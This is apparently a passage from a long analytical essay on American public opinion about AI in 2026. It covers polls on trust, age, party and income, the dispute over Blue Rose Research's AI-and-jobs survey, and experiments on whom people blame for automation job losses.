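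Pew's methods are good by the standards of the polling industry, but those standards have fallen. In October, 88 percent of the panel members Pew approached took part, but the response rate was 3 percent when counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or later dropped out (Park, 2026, *Methodology*). Nearly all respondents answered online. Pew weights its results to match the population, but weighting cannot fully correct for the absence of people who avoid both surveys and computers, and they may like AI even less than those who respond. This problem affects every wave of the survey in much the same way, so the trends are more reliable than the percentages in any single wave.

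A Gallup survey of Generation Z released in March 2026 found that the share who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 percent, while the share who felt excited had fallen from 36 to 22 percent, according to The New Republic. Axios reported that only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

### Whether people trust the makers less than the technology

Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) argues that the public in Europe and the United States trusts AI's makers even less than AI. Pew's February survey seems to support this. In it, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society.

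Comparing trust in AI with trust in its makers is unfair because Pew offered a middle answer on AI's effects, which 31 percent chose. Another 13 percent were unsure. Of those who expected a clearly good or clearly bad effect, 71 percent expected a bad one. AI therefore appears either more or less trusted than its makers, depending on how one counts the people who chose the middle answer or were unsure. A fair comparison would need the same answer choices for both.

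The 59 percent who distrusted AI developers was the same share as in 2024, so the backlash of early 2026 had not made the public as a whole more suspicious of them. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent. More Americans therefore distrusted the regulator than the companies, which is not what one would expect if their suspicion were directed only at the industry.

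In Gallup's survey with Bentley, 27 percent of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but slightly above the 2023 and 2024 figures. "Businesses" includes any bank or shop that uses AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people trust OpenAI or Google.

Comparing companies is harder still. Founders differ in popularity. According to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans aren’t confident in the safety and reliability of cryptocurrency*, 54 percent of Americans had an unfavorable view of Elon Musk and about two-thirds had an unfavorable view of Mark Zuckerberg. But most people have no experience of most AI products. In February 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent used Google's Gemini, 8 percent used Musk's Grok and 6 percent used Anthropic's Claude. This lack of experience weakens one objection to Krugman's account.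 Sun observes that people put OpenAI and Anthropic together under "Big Tech", but that doesn't show that conduct makes no difference to them, because they may never have encountered Anthropic.

### Party, age and income

By 2026, Republicans viewed technology companies more favorably than Democrats did, a reversal from 2019. In 2019, 54 percent of Democrats saw technology companies as a positive influence, compared with 44 percent of Republicans. In Gallup's June 2026 survey, 29 percent of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 13 percent of Democrats. Those two questions differ, but Pew found a similar split when it repeated a question word for word. In 2024, about 60 percent of each party lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the figure was 53 percent among Republicans and 65 percent among Democrats.

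Changes in the relative incomes of Democrats and Republicans in those years could not explain such a reversal. Politics could, since the heads of several large companies stood beside Trump at his inauguration. Part of the reversal may be unrelated to technology, because people usually think better of institutions when their own party holds the White House. In Gallup's 2025 survey, average confidence in institutions was 41 percent among Republicans and 24 percent among Democrats, a gap of 17 points, close to the 16-point gap for technology companies in 2026.

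The parties are closer on AI itself. In a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, 68 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly, Axios reported. In Gallup's survey with Bentley, Republicans were the most willing to trust businesses with AI, but their trust fell the most of any political group, from 41 to 35 percent.

The trend now depends more on age than on party. Between 2022 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 29 to 55 percent among adults under 30, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent. These changes largely cancel out, so Pew's overall figure has barely moved. Gallup also found that young adults had become more negative. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose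 from 29 to 41 percent between 2025 and 2026.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. Young adults have an economic reason to worry, because employers may stop hiring beginners before they lay anyone off. Older people are often undecided rather than reassured. Pew's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* describes older adults as "more unsure".

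Young adults also distrust institutions outside technology. In June 2026, 56 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 62 percent for big business, 64 percent for television news and 66 percent for the presidency. These figures support Merchant and Sun's reading that AI companies are the newest members of a disliked establishment. Banks do not fit this reading, because they are central to the economic establishment but only 30 percent of the same age group had very little confidence in them.

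Confidence in large technology companies barely varies with income, the division most relevant to the scapegoat argument. Gallup found that 18 percent of people in households earning under $50,000 had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the companies, compared with 19 percent of those earning between $50,000 and $100,000 and 20 percent of those earning more. The richest group was, if anything, slightly more likely to have "very little" confidence, at 42 percent compared with 37 percent of the poorest. The difference between the sexes was much larger, with 26 percent of men having confidence in the companies compared with 12 percent of women.

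Poorer households are not more hostile to technology companies than richer ones, as they should be if financial hardship were pushing people to blame those companies. This is modest evidence against the scapegoat reading and for Krugman's, which predicts distrust among comfortable people too. Each income group contained perhaps a few hundred people, so Gallup could have missed a small difference. Household income is also a crude measure of hardship. A family earning $110,000 that expected to be earning $150,000 by now may feel worse off than a retired couple living on $45,000.

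### Use without approval

Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, though how it asked changed somewhat. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, contrasts this rise with public opinion of AI. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, goes further and concludes from Pew's polls on concern about AI that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it".

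Concern about AI did not simply track use of ChatGPT. It rose by 14 points in 2023, when 18 percent of adults had used ChatGPT, then stayed level among adults as a whole while use more than doubled. In 2023, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited, so at least 34 percent were concerned without having used ChatGPT. Most of the worried adults had presumably formed their view from what they had read or heard. This fits Krugman's point that the companies' own forecasts frightened the public, although news coverage and films about dangerous machines could have had the same effect.

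The national totals do not show that people dislike the technology they use. The 49 percent who use chatbots and the 40 percent who expect AI to harm society could be entirely different people. But the two groups must overlap among adults under 30. In February, 66 percent of them used chatbots and 48 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, so at least 14 percent were in both groups, and the real share is probably a good deal higher.

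Chatbot users view the product fairly favorably. Of all adults, 30 percent told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent that chatbots hurt it, so about six in ten users felt some benefit. For creativity, 21 percent reported help and 11 percent harm, and for relationships slightly more people reported harm than help. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens between February 18 and March 1, 2026, about how various technologies had affected their own lives. It found that 30 percent considered AI's effect positive and 26 percent negative. That is much less favorable than the result for smartphones, 65 percent to 13, but it doesn't amount to a broad backlash.

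People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society, but 31 percent expected it to be bad for them personally. The difference is larger for work. Nearly four-fifths of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

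People can rationally expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still feel safe in their own. If everyone believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten, all of them would tell a pollster that AI will reduce the number of jobs, and nine in ten might still feel safe. But this means that much of the hostility comes from people who are judging what AI will do to others rather than describing their own losses. They mostly know about those effects at second hand, and their judgments can be right or badly wrong for reasons unrelated to personal hardship.

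People may use AI they disapprove of for several reasons. Landymore suggests that some feel compelled to use it and that others have employers who require it. In Pew's survey, 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for work, though it is unclear how many had a choice. Competition can have a similar effect. A student who thinks chatbots are ruining education may still use one because everyone else in the class does, and would be glad if nobody had them. This kind of pressure may be part of why both use and resentment have risen among the young.

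In Gallup's surveys with Bentley, the share of Americans who consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, and negative views grew over the same period. These results offer little support for executives' belief that the public will view AI more favorably once it understands the technology.

### Other countries

People in much of the world view AI more favorably than Americans do. Axios reported that the share of people expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025 across the countries in a survey cited by Stanford University's AI Index. Kedrosky's comparison of 30 countries put the United States near the bottom.

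People in these countries use many of the same products from the same American companies. If the technology or its makers' conduct were enough to produce hostility, the hostility should be more evenly spread. The uneven spread is a problem for Krugman's account, although people outside the United States may hear less of what American executives say about jobs. It also favors explanations based on American conditions, including the scapegoat argument, since people have more to blame on others where insecurity is greater.

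The global figures need some care, however, because surveys in poorer countries often reach mainly people who are online, who tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the rest of the population. The global series also ends in 2025, while opinion was still improving. By Gallup's measure, American opinion was improving then too and turned down only in 2026, so the global figures cannot show whether opinion elsewhere also turned down. Euronews describes publics on both sides of the Atlantic as more wary of AI than impressed by it, so Europe is not a clear exception to American wariness.

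### Causes, intensity and behavior

Confidence in technology companies fell between 2024 and 2026. Over the same two years, AI became more capable, graduates found it harder to get work, technology executives allied themselves with a president, and data centers spread. Each of these could explain the decline, and researchers can't tell which did from the trend alone. To separate their effects, researchers need experiments that vary one factor at a time.

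Polls about AI in general also don't show which uses people have in mind when they say it does more harm than good. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 60 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the use of AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, double the share who were comfortable. They were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. An insurer gains when its software refuses a claim, and people may be reacting to that as much as to the software.

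Polls give only limited evidence of how strongly people hold their views. YouGov asked people how six technologies affected their own lives, and AI was the only one that more people rated "very negative" (14 percent) than "somewhat negative" (12 percent). For social media the figures were 11 and 19 percent. So AI has an unusually committed group of opponents, perhaps one adult in seven. But choosing the strongest answer takes no effort, and it doesn't show how much AI matters to these people compared with rent, abortion or immigration. A majority that mildly dislikes AI may have less political effect than a small minority that will vote on the issue.

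Growing distrust of AI has so far had little visible effect on whether people use it. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose by eight points, while the share using ChatGPT rose by ten. Some people have surely quit in protest, but many more have started using it. Using a chatbot at home is easy and private, though, and someone who uses one every day can still vote against a data center.

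## Polls on whom people hold responsible for AI's economic effects

Polls about who gains from AI come closer to measuring whom people hold responsible for its harms than polls about whether it does more harm than good. In June, Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) asked 1,533 American workers and job seekers who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. Fifty-one percent said only or mostly business owners and executives would, 27 percent said owners and workers would benefit equally, 14 percent said nobody would, and 6 percent chose workers. The liberal group Groundwork commissioned the survey, but the question offered a full range of answers and Ipsos recruits its panel by randomly sampling addresses.

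YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that in May, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. They may still expect it to make the country richer. JUST Capital (2026), a nonprofit that ranks companies on their conduct, found that the share of respondents optimistic about AI's effect on economic growth rose from 47 to 59 percent between the fall of 2025 and the summer of 2026.

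Most Americans expect AI's gains to go mainly to people at the top, but they do not necessarily blame the companies that make AI. Most of the workers Ipsos interviewed probably took "business owners / executives" to mean the people who run their own workplace, few of whom build AI.

In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent of Americans thought AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use in order to replace human workers, and the same share thought they wanted more power for themselves. But 71 percent also thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent thought they wanted to make people's tasks easier. Most people evidently think the companies have both good and bad motives. The belief that they want to replace workers is hardly an exaggeration, since several AI companies advertise products that replace workers.

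Many people also distrust the government on AI. CBS News reported that two-thirds of Americans in the same poll doubted that US policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (Axios, 2026) reported that 56 percent of lower-wage workers thought the government was unprepared for AI and 70 percent would stop the development of AI that could eliminate many jobs.

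### The Blue Rose survey

The most widely discussed poll on AI and economic hardship comes from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm headed by the data analyst David Shor. Its presentation, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, combines several online surveys from December 2025 to March 2026. The main questions about jobs come from a March 11 survey of 6,594 people, in which 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. The same share worried that young people would find fewer opportunities, and 72 percent worried that AI would push down wages for people like them.

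In a smaller survey the day before, 67 percent of respondents said they distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. The question combined the two groups, so the result does not show which group people distrusted more.

The presentation also ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Nearly four in five people can be worried about AI and jobs while most of them care more about grocery prices. However, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. If it kept rising through the election campaign, the ranking understates how much AI mattered by November.

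Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is consistent with AI's 29th place, because those issues ranked even lower, but it makes AI sound like a higher priority. Polls that don't give respondents a list of issues suggest that AI is even less of a priority. Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In May, 15 percent named the cost of living, 1 percent named the gap between rich and poor, and less than half a percent named advances in computers or technology. An open question records only what is foremost in people's minds, so it probably understates a worry that many people have but few put first.

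### The objection to the survey

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives part of its funding from technology companies, attacked the presentation in ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda*. Its main complaint is that the questions force people to choose between workers and company profits. One of them asked which should be the government's priority in managing the growth of AI:

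- "Providing help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI" by funding new jobs and basic benefits, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit".
- "Providing incentives for American tech companies to keep innovating" so that America outcompetes the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs".

The first option won by 58 percent to 20, with 22 percent unsure. Half of Trump voters chose it.

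ITIF is right about this question. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 30 want both help for workers and limits on profits, and another 28 want the help but would leave profits alone. The second group will probably still choose the option that combines the two, because the only alternative includes eliminating American jobs. The pollster then reports that 58 percent would put workers ahead of profits, although only 30 percent wanted to limit profits. Asking about help for workers and limits on profits separately would have avoided the problem.

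Some of ITIF's other objections are weaker. It accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of an economy "already rigged for the elite", but that phrase comes from a summary written for readers of the presentation. Blue Rose had asked respondents in a separate survey three months earlier whether the economy was "rigged for the elite" or "mostly fair for everyone", and 64 percent chose "rigged" while 26 percent chose "fair". ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried a result showing 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic about AI's future development. But ITIF leaves out another result on the same slide, which showed 18 percent optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. YouGov's more neutral poll found 25 percent optimistic and 51 percent pessimistic on much the same question.

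Blue Rose and ITIF both have an interest in the answer. Blue Rose works to elect Democrats, and its presentation ends with tests of which videos raise support for them. One script warns that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF calls that figure baseless, though it is not far from what the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla has predicted. ITIF's corporate donors would lose money under the limits on profits that Blue Rose's respondents appeared to support. Even so, ITIF concedes that the public's anxieties are real and says that governments do a poor job of helping displaced workers find new jobs.

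Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) and YouGov found similar levels of fear, at just over half of the public. Questions about people's own jobs produce much lower figures, as in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a brief on registered voters' views.

| Pollster | What people said | Percent |
|---|---|---|
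| Blue Rose Research | Concerned that they or a family member will lose a job to AI within a year | 56 |
| Blue Rose Research | Concerned that they or a family member will lose a job within a year, no cause given | 52 |
| Reuters | Worried that AI could put someone in the household out of work | 53 |
| YouGov | Somewhat or very worried that AI will replace jobs the family depends on | 51 |
| Toscano and Stone | Fairly or very worried that AI will take their own job within two years | 27 |
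| Ipsos | Expect AI to replace their own job (employed people) | 6 |

In the first two rows, more people worry about losing a job to AI than about losing a job for any reason, even though the second worry includes the first. The difference is small, but it suggests that the "concern" in these polls is partly a reaction to the mention of AI.

ITIF's criticism therefore does not undermine the finding that most Americans fear AI's effect on jobs. The finding that they would limit profits to help workers has not been fairly tested. Blue Rose's central claim, that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat", has the least support. The firm asked about living costs in December and about AI and jobs in March, but it did not ask whether people thought AI had made their lives less affordable. ITIF suspects that voters' underlying grievance is inflation and stagnant wages. If so, Blue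 Rose has linked AI to a hardship with other causes, much as Poulos says the public is doing.

### Who should own AI and who should pay

Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that a plurality wanted every citizen to own an equal share of these systems. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more supportive of private ownership than Democrats, but more of them favored broad sharing than private ownership. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, sees this as a sign of "a bit of a socialist streak".

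The scenario explains much of the result. In a world without wages, people who own no machines have no income, so it is prudent for them to want a share even if they think the present owners have done nothing wrong. When Blue Rose asked in March about protecting workers from job losses caused by AI, 54 percent wanted the government to ensure that there were new jobs and only 17 percent preferred direct payments.

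The March survey also asked who should pay for a program to protect workers from those losses. By 49 percent to 27, people preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI to a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Harris voters agreed, by 47 to 33. This is one of the few results that distinguish AI companies from the very rich as a class. But the program was for damage done by AI, and it is an ordinary idea of fairness that whoever causes damage should pay for it. The result would look more like scapegoating if people also wanted AI companies to pay for expensive housing.

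Advocacy groups have found higher levels of agreement by asking questions that are easier to agree with. The New Republic reported on a survey of 2,511 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a group allied with the progressive Working Families Party. In it, 73 percent agreed that "AI should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". There seems to be little reason for anyone to disagree with that statement, including an AI executive.

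Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that voters thought, by 54 percent to 15, that technology chief executives should stay out of politics entirely. Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, published the results through the Rainey Center, a policy institute. The finding fits the view that AI founders have become part of a resented elite, but it would be more informative alongside answers to the same question about bankers, oil executives or film stars.

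### Republican voters and rapid AI development

The brief by Toscano and Stone comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes a national law that would stop states from regulating AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 people, with extra interviews in Michigan and five Republican states, and showed them statements about AI without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man and "is operating to install a rich and powerful elite". Thirty-two percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilization has ever created, and 31 percent disagreed.

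Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are skeptical of "accelerationism", the view that AI should develop as fast as possible, but their figures are less clear. More people agreed (35 percent) than disagreed (21 percent) with a statement by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that called for cutting red tape so that American AI companies could win. The largest group neither agreed nor disagreed.

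They also tested how candidates' positions on AI affect votes. Each respondent read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Trump voters favored Republicans who would hold the companies liable. Republican voters nationally were close to neutral on the other two positions. But in the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican candidates who supported limiting state regulation lost support even among Republican voters, while Republican voters in Democratic states favored them.

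Toscano and Stone acknowledge that what people tell a pollster about changing their vote is a poor guide to what they will do. Also, none of the three positions concerned jobs or wealth. The experiment shows that some Republican voters will punish politicians who side with AI companies, but their reasons may have more to do with children and states' rights than with inequality.

### Party differences in use and fear

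Fear of losing a job to AI might reflect the kind of work people do. Bloom and Makridis (2026) examined this in *The Politics of AI*, using data from Gallup's panel of American workers. At the end of 2025, 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. The gap averaged 4.8 points over 2024 and 2025. Among workers with the same level of education, it shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Among workers of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to be frequent users. Democrats use AI more because more of them have degrees and office jobs, and party loyalty does not seem to contribute.

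Across 2024 and 2025, 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans thought AI or other technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the first quarter of 2026, the gap was 4.2 points, presumably with Democrats more fearful. Bloom and Makridis report that differences in education and work did not account for it. In the Reuters poll in June, 61 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI, according to The State of AI.

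The 4.2-point gap is modest and comes from only one quarter's data. But if people in similar jobs fear AI differently according to party, some of the fear comes from what they hear from politicians and the news. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) offers some support. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

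### AI compared with other causes

No published American poll from 2026 appears to have offered respondents both technology companies and other causes of inequality, which is necessary to find out whether people blame the companies more. The nearest substitute is a survey from the spring of 2024, in which Pew Research Center asked people in 36 countries how much each of six factors contributed to inequality. Pew's *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World* reports that the median share answering "a great deal" was 60 percent for the political influence of the rich, 48 percent for problems with education, and 31 percent for robots and computers doing work that people used to do. Only racial and ethnic discrimination scored lower than robots and computers.

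Americans showed a similar pattern. Among those who described themselves as lower or lower middle class, 26 percent thought automation contributed a great deal to inequality, compared with 15 percent of the upper and upper middle classes. By contrast, 80 percent of liberals and 48 percent of conservatives thought the political influence of the rich contributed a great deal. This is fairly strong evidence that the public did not see machines as the main cause of inequality in 2024, but weaker evidence about how it saw technology companies. Pew asked about robots and computers rather than their makers, and someone thinking of Elon Musk could have chosen the influence of the rich. The survey also predates the worst of the backlash.

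In a more recent poll, reported in *Americans blame Trump for the cost-of-living crisis*, Morris (2026) asked 1,520 adults in May to choose the one person or group most responsible for living costs. Forty-one percent chose Trump and his administration, 16 percent Joe Biden, and 11 percent large corporations and their chief executives. Technology companies were not a separate option. Some people would have chosen them, but they would have needed to draw heavily from every other answer to come near Trump's share. This contradicts the idea that people direct their anger about hardship at AI because they have no other identifiable target.

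Polls that make people choose only one culprit don't show how many they blame. In a 2025 survey for The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, six in ten respondents blamed Trump for living costs and more than half also blamed billionaires and corporations, according to AlterNet's *Most Americans say Trump responsible for rising prices*.

Electricity bills are the one economic harm for which pollsters have routinely listed AI's infrastructure alongside other causes. *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew survey from March of people whose home energy costs had risen. Sixty-four percent thought a major reason was that utility companies wanted to make more money. Data centers came second at 43 percent, just ahead of the cost of the grid at 40 percent. Answers about utilities and data centers hardly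 differed by party. People whose costs had risen a lot were more likely than others to cite most of the reasons. The scapegoat argument depends on blame for one cause crowding out blame for the rest, which was not visibly happening here.

In another March poll of registered voters, 15 percent blamed data centers for rising electricity costs, and 22 percent said companies were using data centers as an excuse to raise profits. The Center Square (2026), a news service, added the two answers together and reported that 37 percent blamed data centers, more than the 27 percent who blamed general inflation. The total is misleading because the 22 percent apparently thought data centers were the scapegoat.

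The share of people who link job losses to AI depends on whose losses are counted. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) found that in the summer of 2025, 73 percent of people who had lost a job in the past year said AI had nothing to do with it, and 13 percent said it had played a part. The sample was only 139 people, and AI has improved a great deal since. A year later, Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Both figures can be accurate, because many people can report the same layoff. But people who hear about a layoff secondhand may also know less about its cause.

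Cyrus Beschloss, whose firm ran the poll for Axios, suspects that young people are unhappy with nearly everything and find it "easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". Others, by contrast, expect people to blame AI because its makers are famous and easy to picture.

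## Experiments on how people assign blame for lost jobs

Polls record whom people blame for lost jobs but rarely show why. Survey experiments help show why, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different accounts of a lost job and compare the responses. Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT and deal with factory robots. Their results run against the prediction that people make technology a scapegoat. When machines took jobs, Americans tended to turn against immigrants and foreign trade instead.

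### Blame that fell on foreigners

The political scientist Nicole Wu described this pattern in *Misattributed blame* (2021). Technology had eliminated more factory jobs than trade had, yet the candidates in the 2016 presidential election argued mostly about trade and immigration. Wu matched the job descriptions of 2,652 workers in a national survey of voters in that election to estimates of how easily machines could do those jobs. Workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration, even after Wu controlled for the usual explanations of such views. Only three of the 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

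Wu's study was not an experiment. Workers were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so it cannot prove that the threat of automation caused the hostility. The routine factory work that suits robots is often also the work that companies can most easily move abroad, so a machine operator who opposes free trade may be right about the danger to his own job. Wu also measured opposition to policies, which is not quite the same as blame. Experiments could test whether people would stop blaming foreigners if somebody told them about automation.

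Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments in which she told participants how many jobs automation threatened. Their views on immigration and trade did not change in any of them, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*. They did not become more supportive of retraining programs either. Zhang published the results in 2022 as *No Rage Against the Machines*. She suggested that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Donald Trump, and that a sense of threat from outsiders might matter more. That may be so, but a short text is a weak treatment, and someone who has heard for ten years that Mexico took the factory jobs is unlikely to change her mind about trade after reading one.

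*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) reports an experiment with a different result. After reading about technology displacing workers, Republicans became more likely to want tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats became more likely to want higher tariffs. Both groups remained reluctant to restrict the technology. When each party's opinion shifts on a different issue, an average over everyone can hide the shifts, which may explain part of the difference from Zhang's findings.

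The psychologists Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found something similar when they asked people to decide whom a company should lay off. In one version the company was adopting technology to do its workers' tasks, and in the other it was restructuring. Participants who read about the technology chose to dismiss a larger percentage of immigrants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*

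These findings support half of the scapegoat argument. If Wu is right, people do blame the wrong target for lost jobs, and they pick one they already dislike. But they blamed foreigners, while technology, the larger cause, escaped blame. *Misattributed blame* gives several reasons why: people enjoyed the convenience of technology, automation happened out of public view, politicians had no simple remedy to offer, and no group of people was easy to cast as the enemy. Most of those reasons had weakened by 2026, when many Americans were wary of AI, data centers were large and visible, and several AI founders were household names.

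### What people want done about a layoff

A more direct method is to describe one layoff and change only its cause. Rodrik and Di Tella (2019), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, did this in the summer of 2018. They analyzed answers from 5,685 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about a garment factory. The control group's article mentioned no job losses. Six other groups read that the factory was about to close because of falling demand, new labor-saving technology, mistakes by its managers, or one of three kinds of outsourcing. Participants then chose whether the government should do nothing, help the workers financially, or restrict imports.

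At the outset, fewer than 12 percent of people wanted import restrictions, and far more preferred financial help. Reading about the closure raised demand for financial help by a tenth or less, but raised demand for import restrictions by between 20 and 200 percent, depending on the cause. The increase was largest when the cause was outsourcing, but demand also rose when the cause was technology, even though a tariff doesn't stop an American factory from buying a machine. Support for import restrictions was six percentage points higher when the jobs went to Cambodia than when they went to France.

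The exception was bad management, which made people want more help for the workers but hardly any more protection from imports. Rodrik and Di Tella suggest that people did not want to reward the managers, since a tariff helps an employer as well as its staff. Of the older research, this result is the most relevant to the dispute over AI companies, because it suggests that what people want done depends on who is at fault. In the technology version, nobody had done anything wrong. People might respond differently to a layoff if they read that an AI company had set out to eliminate the job.

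The control group in this experiment read about a factory with no layoffs, so the results combine people's reaction to the layoffs with their reaction to the cause. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) separated the two. All 2,977 participants, a sample matched to the US population, read that a food manufacturer was dismissing 20 percent of its workforce. Some also read that machines would replace the workers. This added detail made no measurable difference to support for retraining, financial help, higher taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs or limits on immigration.

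If anything, naming robots as the reason for the layoffs made people more forgiving of firms. Among people who read no explanation, 35.7 percent thought firms were justified in replacing workers with robots that did better work at lower cost. The share was 4.2 percentage points higher among those told about the robots. About 84 percent of those who read no explanation said firms should be responsible for helping the workers they dismissed, and just over 70 percent said the government should. However, people can think a firm should help its former workers without blaming it for the layoffs. The firm in question also made food, and Ladreit did not ask about the company that made the robots.

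One of Ladreit's explanations is that people did not feel personally at risk. The article made them more worried about American workers in general but not about their own jobs. Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* offers some support for this. They told American workers how likely people in their own occupations were to lose their jobs to automation, which changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. So the threat may have seemed too remote to make people angry in earlier experiments. Ladreit surveyed people in August and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release made the threat seem closer to many office workers.

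Ladreit also looked at people who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition. When the article gave no cause for the layoffs, they supported tariffs and immigration limits more than other people did. When it named machines as the cause, the difference disappeared. This is the best experimental evidence for Wu's view that people oppose trade partly because they are mistaken about why jobs were lost. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and it conflicts with Wu's own experiment, in which mentioning machines increased hostility to foreigners. Perhaps people correct a mistake about a particular layoff more readily than they change their general outlook.

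### Domestic machines and foreign rivals

Chaudoin and Mangini doubt that people are mistaken at all. In Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, they argue that a voter who correctly understands what machines and imports each do to employment can still sensibly prefer to fight imports. They set this out in a mathematical model. An economic change such as a new machine or cheap imports makes the country richer overall but harms some workers. The government can respond by blocking part of the change, for example with a tariff or a limit on automation, or by letting it happen and transferring money from the winners to the losers. The incomes of the two groups are then:

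- Winners: I + αA(p) − t
- Losers: I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

I is what each group earned before the change. The variable p measures how much of the change the government blocks, and A(p) is the country's total gain, which shrinks as p rises. The number α is greater than 1, so the winners gain more than the whole country does and the losers end up worse off. The amount t is taken from the winners, and the losers receive ℓ(t), which is smaller because some of the money is wasted.

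In the paper's numerical example, each group starts with an income of 10, the total gain is 10 − p², and α is 1.25. A transfer of t from the winners gives the losers the natural logarithm of t + 1. If the government does nothing, the winners have 22.5 and the losers 7.5. If voters want to raise the losers' income to 8.5, they can block the change with p set to 2, which leaves the winners with 17.5. A transfer of about 1.7 also gives the losers 8.5 but leaves the winners with about 20.8. Someone who cared only about incomes would therefore choose the transfer.

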